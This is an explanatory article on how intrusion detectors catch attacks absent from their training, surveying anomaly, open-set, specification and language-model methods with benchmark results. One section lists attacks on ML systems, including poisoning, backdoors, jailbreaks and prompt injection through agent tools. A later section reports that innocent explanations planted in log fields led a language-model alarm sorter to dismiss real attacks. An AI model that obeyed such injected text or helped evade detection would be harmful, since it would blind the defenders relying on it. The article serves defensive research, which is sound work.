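# Detecting unknown attacks on machine learning systems with intrusion detection methods

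## What is intrusion detection, and when is an attack unknown?

Intrusion detection is the practice of watching a running computer system or network for signs of attack. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as monitoring events and analysing them for violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policy. An intrusion detection system is software that does this automatically and raises an alarm for a person to investigate. Some of these systems monitor network traffic, while others run on a single machine and monitor its logs, running programs and file changes. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) traces such tools to the security community's early admission that full and provable protection could not be achieved in practice, which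 meant that some attacks would get through and need to be detected.

Intrusion detection goes back to a consulting report, James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). The firm's client already kept records of who had run which job on its machines and which files the job had used. These records, called audit trails, had grown out of billing. The firm assumed they would also reveal a "normal" range for each user's working hours, job lengths and amount of data read. A thief with a colleague's password (a "masquerader") looks legitimate to the computer, but adds to the owner's own use, perhaps at odd hours or in odd amounts. Authorised people who abuse their access are harder to spot because they may not add any use. The "clandestine user" is the hardest to spot because they control the machine well enough to stop it from recording anything.

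In one crude example from the report, the firm counted five users' logons in each hour of two different days, squared the difference for each hour, and added up the 24 results. The users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a cutoff of 30, for example, would flag two of them. Both may have done nothing wrong, because a high score shows only an irregular pattern, which a masquerader might have caused. Someone who normally logs on at every hour of the day can never trigger an alarm for unusual hours. The firm also suggested a much blunter check, an immediate alert when failed logons from one connection point exceed a set number.

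In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that used statistical profiles of behaviour and did not depend on a particular type of computer. Many later systems followed this model. One system that grew out of her work at the research institute SRI International combined statistical profiles with hand-written rules for known intrusions. Most products still combine the two approaches in some form.

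### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection raises an alarm when activity matches a stored description of a known attack, while anomaly detection raises one when activity departs from a learned profile of normal behaviour. A malware example from the NIST guide shows the difference.

Suppose malware arrives by email as an attachment named freepics.exe. A signature detector with that file name in its list finds the match and raises an alarm. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the detector raises no alarm, even though the program inside is the same. Better signatures describe something the attacker cannot change so easily. For Snort, a widely used open-source detector, Rimmer and colleagues give the example of a signature that matches web requests containing "etc/passwd", the location of the list of user accounts on a Linux server. An attacker who wants that file has to request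 it somehow, though encoding the characters differently may still hide the request.

Suppose the recipient opens freepics2.exe on a computer that an anomaly detector has monitored for weeks. The detector has built a profile of how many emails the computer usually sends, how many connections it opens and how hard its processor works. When the malware starts emailing copies of itself to everyone in the address book, the counts leave their usual range and the detector raises an alarm. The method appeals to people worried about new attacks because it doesn't need a description of the malware in advance.

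Anomaly-based detection raises an alarm after the infection, and the analyst learns that something is unusual but not what it is. Malware that sends little data and works slowly may stay within the normal range. Harmless events often fall outside it. NIST gives the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files, which will look like an attack if it did not run while the detector was building its profile of normal activity.

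NIST also describes a method in which vendors specify how a communication protocol should work and the detector looks for violations. For example, if usernames should have at most 20 characters, one with 1,000 is suspicious. This method needs neither attack descriptions nor a learned profile, and it can also detect a new attack if the attack violates the protocol.

### Machine learning as detector and as target

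Analysts used to write and adjust detection rules by hand. This became impractical as traffic grew, and by the 1990s researchers were trying machine learning instead. In a typical design, software groups the packets of one connection into a "flow" and summarises it as a row of numbers, such as packet counts, sizes and arrival times. A model then learns from many such rows. As Rimmer and colleagues explain, a model that learns from recorded attacks can recognise traffic similar enough to them, while a model that learns from harmless traffic can flag departures from it. Using machine learning therefore does not guarantee that a detector can find new attacks, and many such detectors are closer to flexible signatures. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* describes a component of this kind, which runs inside Snort beside the ordinary signatures and looks for new variants of known exploits.

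Machine learning has a separate role as the thing under attack. A spam filter, a language model, or an AI agent that reads files and sends email is a system somebody may want to subvert, and its owner may want an intrusion detection system for it. Attackers can reach such a system at several points:

- Training data: an attacker slips in examples that teach the model something false, or that plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour which appears only when a secret trigger is present.
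- Single inputs: an attacker alters one image, file or network flow so that the model misjudges it.
- Series of queries: an attacker sends many inputs and uses the answers to copy the model or to find its mistakes.
- Prompts: an attacker words a request so that a language model gives help it is trained to refuse, which is called a jailbreak.
- An agent's tools: an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent opens through a tool call, a request to an outside program.

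A learned detector has both roles, because it is itself a model that can be attacked. NIST warned in 2007 that an attacker could begin with small amounts of malicious activity and increase them so slowly that an anomaly detector learns to treat them as normal. This is an attack on training data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacked network detectors at two of the other points. One technique computed small changes to a malicious flow that should lower its score. Another queried the detector repeatedly, changing one feature at a time and keeping each change that made the flow look less like an attack.

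### Degrees of novelty

Attacks can be new to different degrees. In password guessing, for example, a *repeat* uses the same tool and the same list of passwords against another account. In a *variant*, the attacker still guesses passwords, but more slowly or from many computers. Attacks that work in the same way form an *attack family*, so a variant belongs to the same family as the original attack.

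A detector might be trained only on password guessing and port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine to see which services it runs. A botnet, a group of hijacked computers taking orders from a remote server, works differently from both, so it is a *new family* for that detector. This makes it an unknown attack, meaning one from a family absent from the detector's training data and rules. Whether an attack is unknown therefore depends on the detector. Security researchers have studied botnets for decades, but a botnet is still unknown to a detector whose training data and rules don't cover botnets.

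An *unknown unknown* is an unknown attack of a kind the defenders did not anticipate. Such an attack can be especially hard to detect because people choose a detector's input data in advance, and that data may contain no trace of the attack. For example, a flow record holds counts and timings but not the content of the packets. If an attack leaves a trace only in the content, a detector that uses flow records cannot find it, however much it is trained.

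Security writers often call new attacks "zero-day", which hides these distinctions. Cisco refers to "zero-day variants", while Zaro reserves the term for families absent from training. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, used it for attacks that were new to a rule set, and tested the common belief that signatures cannot detect them. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Snort detected 17% of the 183 attacks that were new to the rules, and only 54% of the 173 that the rules should in theory have covered. Holm then examined how the new attacks had matched, how prone those signatures were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, and gave a conservative estimate of 8.2% for the detection rate on new attacks. So an old rule sometimes detects a new attack that resembles an old one, and having a rule for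 an attack doesn't guarantee detecting it.

How much these distinctions matter in practice depends on what new attacks are usually like. UCI KDD's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for a 1999 contest, reports that some experts believed most novel attacks are variants of known ones, and that the known signatures can be enough to catch them. If they were right, a detector that handles variants well would handle most new attacks. The contest data provided some test of this belief, since 14 attack types appeared only in the test data, in addition to the 24 in the training data. Holm's figures only weakly support the belief, since Snort missed more than four in five of the attacks that were new to its rules.

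### Measuring detection

The usual measures all come from counting alarms. Here are invented results for a detector that has examined 10,200 events:

| Event | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack from a family in the training data | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Attack from an unseen family | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harmless event | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. It is 99% for the familiar families and 30% for the unseen one. Pooling the two gives 129 out of 200, or 64.5%, which describes neither group and would change with the mix of attacks in the test. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. At this rate, 100 of the 229 alarms are false, and the proportion of false alarms rises as attacks become rarer.

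Most detectors score each event and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Zaro scored harmless flows kept out of training and set each threshold at the value that 99% of them stayed below, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. James P. Anderson Co. had proposed reporting any measurement more than 2.58 standard deviations from a user's average. The firm described such values as lying in the "five percent range", but if measurements follow a normal distribution, only about 1% are that far from the average, so the two thresholds give roughly the same false positive rate.

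AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless event, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot replace a detection rate: a detector can rank attacks well and still raise no alarms. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained two detectors without two attack families, then tested them on 159 flows from those families. Neither detector raised an alarm on any of these flows. One still had an AUROC of 0.755, because its scores for the attacks tended to be higher than its scores for harmless traffic but stayed under the threshold. The other had an AUROC of 0.431, which is worse than chance. The sample is small, and 157 of the flows came from a single family, but one example is enough to show that this can happen.

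All these numbers also depend on future data resembling the test data. Distribution shift is a change, over time or between places, in the data a detector receives compared with its training data, and it can happen without an attacker. When Zaro trained three detectors on the earlier part of each traffic recording and tested them on the later part, the false positive rate was between 1.4% and 1.6% instead of the intended 1%.

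Zaro compared how well four detectors handle different degrees of novelty, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic, and a target false positive rate of 1% throughout. On new flows from attack families in the training data, every detector caught at least 99.9%. These rates are upper bounds, because near-identical flows from one attack session could land in both the training and the test data. Zaro then altered the attacks, changing only features an attacker controls, such as packet sizes and timing, and at most roughly doubling a typical feature's value. Under the strongest alterations, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7%. The last test, the held-out-family test, trained each detector without one attack family and measured how much of that family it then caught. Averaged over six families, detection fell to 76.2% for the best detector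 and 22.8% for the worst.

Zaro had not set out to show this. The original design used altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and the held-out families were only meant to confirm that this worked. It didn't, likely because an altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family may be far from any known attack. The detector that does best on altered attacks also won't reliably do best on new families. Two of the four detectors, a random forest and a related method called XGBoost, were practically tied on altered attacks at about 99.7%, but the random forest caught 76.2% of attacks from new families and XGBoost caught 40.2%.

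This kind of experiment cannot test detection of unknown unknowns, because nobody can put an attack they haven't thought of in a test set. Somebody had already recorded and labelled each held-out family, and the designers of the flow features knew that attacks of these kinds existed. Detection rates for unknown unknowns may well be lower, since nobody will have chosen the features with them in mind, but a held-out-family test cannot measure how much lower.

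## How can a detector flag an attack it has never seen?

A detector can flag an attack it has never seen if the attack has a property the detector checks for. The detector might check whether activity is far from normal, whether it fits a known category, or whether the rules allow it. Each check assumes something about how attacks differ from harmless activity, and the detector misses attacks that don't fit that assumption.

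### Learning only what is normal

Some anomaly detectors train only on harmless activity and score each new event by how unusual it is. This assumes that an attack will look unusual in the features they measure.

The 1980 proposal by James P. Anderson Co. compared each measurement with the user's average separately, which misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how measurements vary together. Suppose harmless sessions average 100 packets and 10 seconds, with standard deviations of 20 packets and 2 seconds. The correlation between the two is 0.8, so sessions with more packets usually last longer. A new session sends 130 packets in 7 seconds. Each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, but the combination is unusual because a session with that many packets would normally last longer than average.

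If z₁ and z₂ are the two deviations, measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For this session, z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −1.5, so D² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. If harmless sessions follow a normal distribution, 99% of them have a D² below 9.21, so the detector flags this one. With more features, the formula becomes D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where x is the session, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances.

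Suppose an attacker sends 130 packets over 13 seconds. Both deviations are +1.5, so D² is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5, and the attack passes. This detector misses any attack that keeps packets and seconds in their usual proportion and doesn't send too many packets, whatever the packets contain.

The Mahalanobis distance also draws a single ellipse around normal activity. If harmless sessions form two clusters, such as short web requests and long nightly backups, the ellipse covers the empty space between them, and an attack in that space passes too. A one-class support vector machine can draw a boundary that follows each cluster. It scores a session x by its similarity to the training sessions xᵢ:

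f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − b

The exponential term is 1 for identical sessions and shrinks towards 0 as sessions become less similar. Training chooses the offset b and the weights αᵢ, most of which end up at zero. The detector raises an alarm when f(x) is negative, which means the session is outside the boundary, so it misses any attack that falls inside. The setting ν limits the share of training sessions outside the boundary, so ν = 0.01 leaves out at most 1%. The other setting, γ, controls how closely the boundary follows the data. If γ is too high, the detector flags harmless sessions that differ slightly from the recorded ones, and if it is too low, the boundary again encloses the gaps in the data.

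An isolation forest measures how easily a session can be separated from the others. It builds many random trees, each from a small sample of the harmless data. Each tree splits its sessions into two groups at a random cut-off between the lowest and highest values of a random feature, then splits each group the same way until every session is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual sessions tend to be alone after few splits because they have few neighbours.

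To score a new session, the detector sends it down every tree, averages the number of cuts it passes through, h, and computes 2^(−h/c), where c is the average number of cuts expected for the sample size used to build each tree. For samples of 256 sessions, c is about 10.2. A session that needs 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. Since each cut uses one feature, an unusual combination like 130 packets in 7 seconds takes more cuts to isolate than a single extreme value would. The trees also contain no cuts beyond the range of their training data, so if nothing else differs, a flood of a million packets gets the same score as a session just above the largest packet count in training.

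An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. Zaro trained one that compresses 82 features of each flow into 64 numbers, then into 16, and expands them again. Its score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the copy. The assumption is that 16 numbers are enough to describe the regular patterns of harmless traffic but not enough to describe an attack, so the network will copy the attack badly. *A Synergistic Approach in Network Intrusion Detection by Neurosymbolic AI* (Bizzarri, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method applied to individual packets.

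The smallest possible case shows what can go wrong. Take the packet count and duration from before, and a linear autoencoder that has to squeeze both into one number. The best it can do is store roughly how big the session is and assume the usual proportion between packets and seconds. With both features measured in standard deviations, the scores are:

| Session | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared reconstruction error |
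|---|---:|---:|
| 130 packets in 7 seconds | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 130 packets in 13 seconds | 2.5 | 0 |
| 300 packets in 30 seconds | 111.1 | 0 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the cut-off for reconstruction error is about 1.3, so the autoencoder flags the first session. It does not flag the third, which it reconstructs perfectly because the ratio between its two values is normal, even though both are ten standard deviations above average. Larger autoencoders are less predictable, but they can also reconstruct an attack well if it consists of patterns they learned from harmless traffic.

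All four methods have trouble with unusual but harmless activity. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack has to look more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic, and Zaro points out that networks carry a long tail of odd but harmless flows. Zaro says this is why the isolation forest and the autoencoder caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on average, despite AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. The methods also need training data free of attacks, since they may learn an attack already under way as normal.

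One response is to add up several weak signs instead of waiting for one strong one. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company with 35 kinds of logs. One of the detectors there learns the usual order of events for each user or device, and flags an event that rarely follows the previous two. The system gives each such signal a weight w between 0 and 1, and updates the risk r of the user or device concerned:

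r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the alarm level of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so an attacker who waits days between steps could stay below the alarm level. Canale also passed part of each signal's weight to linked users and devices, which raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81% at the same limit of ten false alarms a day. Canale says these are best-case figures because the simulated company logged everything and its records showed which accounts and devices belonged together.

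### Rejecting what fits no known class

An open-set classifier learns several classes, such as harmless traffic, port scans and password guessing, and can also label traffic as "unknown". Unlike an anomaly detector, it can identify the type of a known attack.

The simplest version uses the classifier's confidence. A neural classifier computes a score sₖ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). If the highest probability is below a threshold, the system labels the input "unknown". This works only if unknown inputs get low probabilities, an assumption stated in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

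Detectors often fail to flag attacks they have never seen. Ordinary training places boundaries between the known classes, but the regions on either side of a boundary extend indefinitely, so a classifier can become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an input at position x the scores x and −x. At x = 1, the favoured class gets a probability of 88%. At x = 10, which may be far from anything in the training data, it gets more than 99.9999%.

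Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, compared a classifier of this kind with one whose probabilities fall to zero far from the training data. They used the 1999 contest data, where some attack types appear only in the test set. Without an "unknown" option, the second classifier was less accurate, at 90.1% against 91.1%. With the option, it outperformed the first once accuracy on the unseen types made up at least about 7% of the total score. They present this as a check of the theory, since the data are too old to represent a modern network. They also argue that sorting traffic into just "attack" and "harmless" doesn't avoid the problem, because an unfamiliar input can still be put in the wrong class.

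OpenMax applies the idea to neural networks. After training, it averages the activations near the network's output for each known class, then fits a curve (a Weibull distribution) to the distances between training examples and that average. If a new input is unusually far from a class average, OpenMax moves part of the input's score for that class to an "unknown" class. Suppose an input scores 8 for harmless traffic and 2 for port scans, and the curve gives its distance from the harmless average a weight of 0.9. OpenMax then moves 7.2 of the 8 points to "unknown", which wins if the port-scan score stays at 2. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes OpenMax among the methods for finding new attacks, and *C²T-OpenMax* (2026) uses a version of it to recognise unfamiliar WiFi devices. The WiFi version also labels an input "unknown" when the highest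 remaining score is too low.

Distance seems to be better than confidence at identifying unknown traffic, at least from unfamiliar applications. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tested both on encrypted traffic from Microsoft Teams, a game and a game-streaming service, none of which were in the training data. With both rules set to accept the same share of known traffic, the confidence rule mistook 61% of the unknown traffic for something known, and the distance rule mistook 34%. Nobody had designed these applications to escape detection, so an attacker would probably escape it more often.

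Distance-based detection fails when an unknown input lands close to a known class. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* argues that training a network to classify known traffic better can make this more likely. The network learns to tell known classes apart by spreading them out, so they cover more of the space where an unknown input might land.

An attack is hardest for an intrusion detector to catch when the classifier places it near the harmless class. Zaro gave two classifiers a rule that flagged a flow if the top class was an attack, or if it was "harmless" with low confidence. At the chosen threshold, this rule caught exactly the same share of attacks as scoring flows by how unlikely they were to be harmless, so the low-confidence condition added nothing. Neither method can catch an attack that the classifier confidently labels harmless.

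### Resembling a known attack

A classifier trained on known attacks can catch a new family by accident if that family shares the features the classifier uses to recognise the old ones. A denial-of-service attack overloads a server with requests, and a distributed one sends them from many machines at once. Zaro's four main detectors caught practically every flow of the distributed attacks without having trained on any, plausibly because the training data included ordinary denial-of-service attacks that produced similar volumes of traffic.

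The results differed when Zaro reversed the test, putting the distributed attacks in the training data and leaving out the ordinary ones. The two tree-based detectors still caught about 98% of the left-out flows, but the two neural networks caught about 4%. So a detector trained on one attack family won't necessarily recognize another, even if a person would consider the two similar. The outcome can even depend on the random sample used for training. One of the neural networks caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

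An attack that resembles normal use defeats this method most reliably. Of the 159 flows that both detectors missed in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, two imitated ordinary web sessions, and the rest came from bots that contacted their controller only occasionally. Neither kind looked like the floods and scans in the training data. Such a classifier doesn't flag a flow just because it differs from every known attack, whereas a detector trained on normal behaviour might at least have rated these flows as unusual.

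### Listing what is allowed

In specification-based detection, an expert lists what a program, protocol or user may do, and the detector flags anything else. NIST's check for overlong usernames is a simple example. The detector usually doesn't produce a score, since an action is either on the list or not.

Specifications can also cover the order of events. In FTP, a protocol for transferring files, a client normally gives a username, then a password, then asks for files. A detector can follow each connection through these stages. If the server sends a private file before the client has logged in, the detector can flag the violation without knowing which software flaw made it possible.

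Specification-based detection assumes that an attacker has to break a rule at some point, so it misses someone who logs in with a stolen password, asks for files and receives them in the right order. Adding information about people and machines closes some of these gaps. Canale's rules could use the on-call schedule, an inventory of devices and a register of software builds. The simulated attacks included an emergency privilege used when there was no emergency and a program built from unreviewed code. A specification that forbids both would catch them without any examples, but an insider who opens a false emergency first would satisfy the rule on emergency privileges.

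The other weakness is the effort of writing the specification. An incomplete one raises an alarm whenever someone uses a legitimate function that was left out, and a loose one can let attacks go undetected. The method therefore suits programs and protocols with a narrow purpose better than an employee's laptop, where almost any action might be legitimate.

### Judging logs by their meaning

The methods described so far work on numbers or fixed rules. A person reading a log can also consider the purpose of an action. A command that packs up the company's customer records and sends them to an unfamiliar server looks suspicious even to someone who has never seen that exact command. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and attacks, so they might make similar judgments without any training on data from the network they protect.

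In a typical set-up, software turns the log into text, cuts it into pieces that fit the model's input limit, and adds a prompt that explains the task. The model then outputs whether the log shows an attack and why. The score can be a plain yes or no, or a probability that the model writes in its answer. This method can catch a new attack only if the log contains meaningful evidence of it and the model can interpret that evidence.

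Network flows contain little of this meaning, since they are mostly counts and times. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, converted flows into short texts and prompted small language models to classify them. With a minimal prompt, the models often gave the same answer for every flow. They did better with instructions and added warnings such as "high burst rate", but conventional classifiers remained more stable and faster. Further training on labelled flows turns a language model into an ordinary supervised classifier, which tends to do poorly on data unlike its training data. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, trained a language model that matched XGBoost on traffic from the network it was trained on, but it raised an alarm on 78% of harmless flows from another network.

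Logs from individual machines suit language models better because they contain commands, file names and the programs involved. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs from a large public dataset, covering a short period around each attack. All five models recognised all five attacks in the basic yes-or-no task, but they also flagged between 12 and 116 of the 145 harmless pieces of log. An attack counted as found if a model flagged any piece of its log, so a model that flags 80% of harmless pieces would find most attacks without understanding the logs. On a second set of logs, recorded in a lab, one model found all five attacks without a false alarm, though there were only 21 harmless pieces. Many of the false alarms concerned odd names or large amounts of activity, which would also mislead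 a crude anomaly detector.

*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) found the same trade-off in another threat-detection test. One language model caught 85% of critical threats with a false positive rate of 45%, and another caught 96% with a false positive rate of 78%. Three other models, deciding by majority vote, had a false positive rate of 12% but caught only 71% of critical threats.

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate procedure, in which models first picked out suspicious events, then received the linked processes, files and connections, and finally reconstructed the attack. In one older dataset, an average of 84% of what the nine models flagged was malicious. In a noisier, later dataset from the same series, the average was 24%. Sun and colleagues had cut each log around a documented attack, with equally long harmless stretches before and after, so the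 models already had the right part of the log.

Without that help, the task is much harder. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) let five models search databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records by writing their own queries. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events. The share of attacks detected could be higher, because an attack can leave many events and an analyst may need only one of them to start an investigation. The result is still poor for a detector that is supposed to work alone, though stronger models have come out since.

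A language model can also be used more modestly, to sort the alarms of other detectors. In Canale's tests, a model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks. It dismissed more attacks when Canale put innocent explanations in log fields that attackers can write, such as file names and job descriptions. Reinforcement learning also increased these errors in a small model trained to sort alarms, which dismissed 36% of alarms about real attacks of unseen types before that stage of training and 43–86% after it.

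Canale's final system uses a fixed policy to limit the damage. The riskiest alarms go straight to an analyst, and the model, Gemini 4, can dismiss any other alarm only if it is at least 90% confident. The whole system found 57–61% of attacks in the main tests, but only 17% when the attack types had not been used to tune it.

### Could the test attacks be in the training text?

Testing a language model on a family of attacks held out of its training text is hard, because that text includes much of the public internet. It may include the test data, a report on the attack, or a description of the technique.

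The first possibility is realistic, since *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) cites findings that language models have memorised well-known public data tables. Rehman and colleagues also used a public table of network data, but their weak results suggest that any memorisation helped little. *LogSemFuse* (2026), which describes a log detector that uses a language model, warns that the model may have seen the public test logs in training. Without the model's judgment, the detector still had F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, between 0.84 and 1.00. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of its success.

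The evidence from Sun and colleagues doesn't settle whether their models reasoned about the attacks or remembered them. They left dataset names and attack labels out of their prompts, and found no sign of memorised answers when they read the models' output. But the prompts kept file paths, and one attack used a file with the distinctive name "vUgefal", which also appears in the official report on the attack. A model trained on the report could recognise the name without being told which dataset it came from. Sun and colleagues also take the models' weaker results on harder data as a sign of reasoning rather than recall, but those results could also mean that the models remembered less of that data.

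Researchers can make it harder for a model to recall test data it saw in training. Chona and colleagues shifted the times in their recordings and disguised the names of users and machines. New logs also help, because a model can't have memorised a log that didn't exist when it was trained. Anand and colleagues recorded part of their logs themselves, and *OrgForge-IT* (2026) uses synthetic company records to test for insider threats.

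An attack in a new log can still use an old technique. Anand and colleagues took the attacks in their new logs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and followed published instructions for simulating them. Chona and colleagues also used techniques from this catalogue. A language model's training text probably describes many of them, so these tests mostly measure whether the model can recognise a known technique in an unfamiliar log. That ability is useful, and it may be all a defender needs against most attackers, but the tests don't show that a model can recognise an unknown attack. Testing that would require a technique first described after the model's training text was collected.

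## How many unseen attacks do current detectors catch?

In published tests, detectors have caught anywhere from none to nearly all of the attacks missing from their training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of the six detectors in Zaro's comparison caught about three quarters of the attacks from unseen families, and the other five caught less than half. Higher figures mostly come from studies that allowed more false alarms or tested attacks closely related to known ones.

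### Leaving out one family at a time

For the held-out-family test, Zaro removed duplicate flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, leaving about 1.7 million, and then held out one attack family at a time. Each classifier trained on 80,000 harmless flows and up to 15,000 flows from each remaining attack family. Zaro used another 20,000 harmless flows to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and ran the whole test five times with different random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting states.

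Two of the classifiers, the random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two are neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. The isolation forest and the autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic, so every family was new to them. This is the percentage of each unseen family that each detector caught, averaged over the five runs:

| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
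|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

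When the same four classifiers had trained on all six families, they caught at least 99.9% of attacks.

The botnet and web rows are unreliable because each run had only 221 botnet flows and 32 web flows to test. Leaving both out raises XGBoost's average to 53.0% and changes the other classifiers' averages by at most about five points. If every flow counts equally, instead of every family, the random forest catches 85% and XGBoost 70%, since most flows come from the two kinds of flood that these detectors handle well. Counting each family equally probably makes more sense for a defender, because a flood produces thousands of flows and a break-in may produce only a few.

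Even for a large attack family, the detection rate can depend on the random seed. The random forest caught 81–85% of port scans in two runs and 23–26% in the other three, although only the seed differed. A company that trained and tested this detector only once could conclude either that it catches most port scans or that it misses most of them.

The isolation forest caught more port scans than any of the classifiers but missed almost all other attacks. Running it alongside a classifier might help, but it would add its own false alarms. Zaro did not test the combination.

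### Why can a high AUROC go with almost no detection?

The isolation forest and the autoencoder missed most attacks despite average AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. The formula for AUROC, as *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) gives it, explains how this can happen:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(FPR) dFPR

AUROC is the detection rate (TPR) averaged over all false positive rates (FPR) from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of the average. A detector that caught no attacks at false positive rates up to 1% and every attack at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

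Zaro's test included 40,000 harmless flows, so at a 1% false positive rate, about 400 of them score above the threshold. An AUROC of 0.90 means that, on average, 10% of harmless flows, or about 4,000, score higher than a randomly chosen attack. An attack at that average rank scores higher than most harmless traffic but still falls below the threshold.

Classifiers have this problem too. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but detected only 9.7% of them. Across all six families, choosing between XGBoost and the random forest by average AUROC would favor XGBoost (0.966 against 0.963), even though it caught only about half as many attacks.

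Other summary scores can mislead in the same way. In one test in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, both detectors missed all 159 unseen attack flows, yet the weighted F1 score still exceeded 0.97. This score weights each class by its size, and 99.9% of the test flows were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have done just as well.

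The acceptable false positive rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) works this out for an industrial plant whose detector decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false positive rate of 1% causes about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% causes about three. A network with a million harmless flows a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day at 1%. Zaro's limit is therefore loose for a busy network, and a stricter one could only lower the detection rates in the table.

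### Resistance to altered attacks

Zaro's detectors caught at least 90.9% of known attacks after an attacker had altered them, but failed on new families. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro could rule out that they caught the altered attacks only because the alterations were too weak. An optimisation program searched for any permitted alteration that would get an attack past the detector, and in most cases it either found one or proved that none existed. With alterations that at most roughly doubled a typical feature, it proved that XGBoost would still catch practically 100% of the attacks tested, and the random forest at least 99.8%. However, XGBoost missed about 60% of attacks from new families.

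The two results are compatible because altered attacks stay close to known ones, while a new family may be very different. Detection can fall sharply as attacks move further from known ones. The convolutional network caught 90.9% of altered attacks within the usual limit, but only 18.7% when the attacker could change a typical feature by a factor of about five.

Zaro also mixed the features of two known attack families. The detectors caught between 71% and 95% of these hybrids, again a much higher share than for new families. Unlike these hybrids, a real new attack doesn't necessarily lie between two known ones.

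Zaro suggests, but did not check, that the tree-based detectors may resist alterations because they rely on features an attacker can't directly change, such as the server's replies. If so, this would also help explain why the resistance doesn't extend to new attack families, which may leave those features looking normal.

A detector's resistance to alterations does not reliably predict how well it catches new attacks either, as the random forest and XGBoost showed. The tree-based detectors did better than the neural networks on both tests, but the transformer resisted alterations better than the convolutional network and caught slightly fewer new attacks. With only four detectors, the correlation of 0.60 between the two rankings could easily be due to chance.

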